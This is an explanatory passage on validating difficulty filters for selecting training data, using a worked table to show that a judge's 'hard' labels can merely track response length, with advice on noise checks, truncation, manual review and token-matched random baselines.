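Suppose a judge labels 1,000 questions of the same kind as easy or hard. A reference model answers each one, and the developer splits the questions into two equal groups by the length of those answers. A student model then attempts every question.

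| Response length | Judge's label | Questions | Solved by the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Easy | 400 | 280 (70%) |
| Short | Hard | 100 | 70 (70%) |
| Long | Easy | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Long | Hard | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| All | Easy | 500 | 310 (62%) |
| All | Hard | 500 | 190 (38%) |

Overall, the student solves 62% of the questions the judge labelled easy and 38% of those it labelled hard, but within each length band the student solves the same share of both. The overall gap arises only because the judge labelled most questions with long responses hard, so it is not evidence that the judge recognises difficulty apart from response length.

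This doesn't prove that the judge's ratings depended on length, since they may have reflected something real that also makes responses long. But the developer could have sorted the questions just as well by length, without paying for ratings. With real data, ten narrow bands would be better than two, because length still varies a lot within each band when there are only two.

Next, the developer can change the reference model and see how many of the selected questions stay the same. The developer should first run the original model twice, because some of the change will be noise. Chakma and colleagues found an agreement of 0.75 between sets of hard problems from separately trained models, and 0.80 between two evaluations of one model, so most of the apparent difference between models came from random variation in their attempts.

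If the link between length and difficulty disappears when truncated responses are removed, the filter is mostly detecting responses that hit the token limit. But removing them can discard some of the hardest questions. Bao and colleagues kept theirs because dropping them would have removed mainly long reasoning traces. It is safer to report results with and without truncated responses, or to raise the limit on a sample. When Chakma and colleagues raised their limit from 1,024 tokens to 5,120, the share of truncated responses fell from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of hard problems changed no more than it did when they repeated the evaluation with the old limit.

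Someone should also read some of the highest-ranked questions, because a proxy's mistakes tend to be concentrated there. A random sample of 30 doesn't take long to read, and if 10% of the selected questions are broken, it has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The reader should look for missing information, wrong answer keys, repetitive responses and tasks that are long without being hard.

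To find out whether the filter improves training, the developer needs a random baseline with the same token budget. If the filter selects 10,000 examples with an average response of 6,000 tokens, and random examples average 3,000 tokens, the baseline should contain 20,000 examples so that both sets total 60 million tokens. Several random samples are better than one, because Xia and colleagues' five samples from the same pool produced scores up to 2.4 points apart. If a judge compares the trained models, the developer should also use length-controlled win rates.
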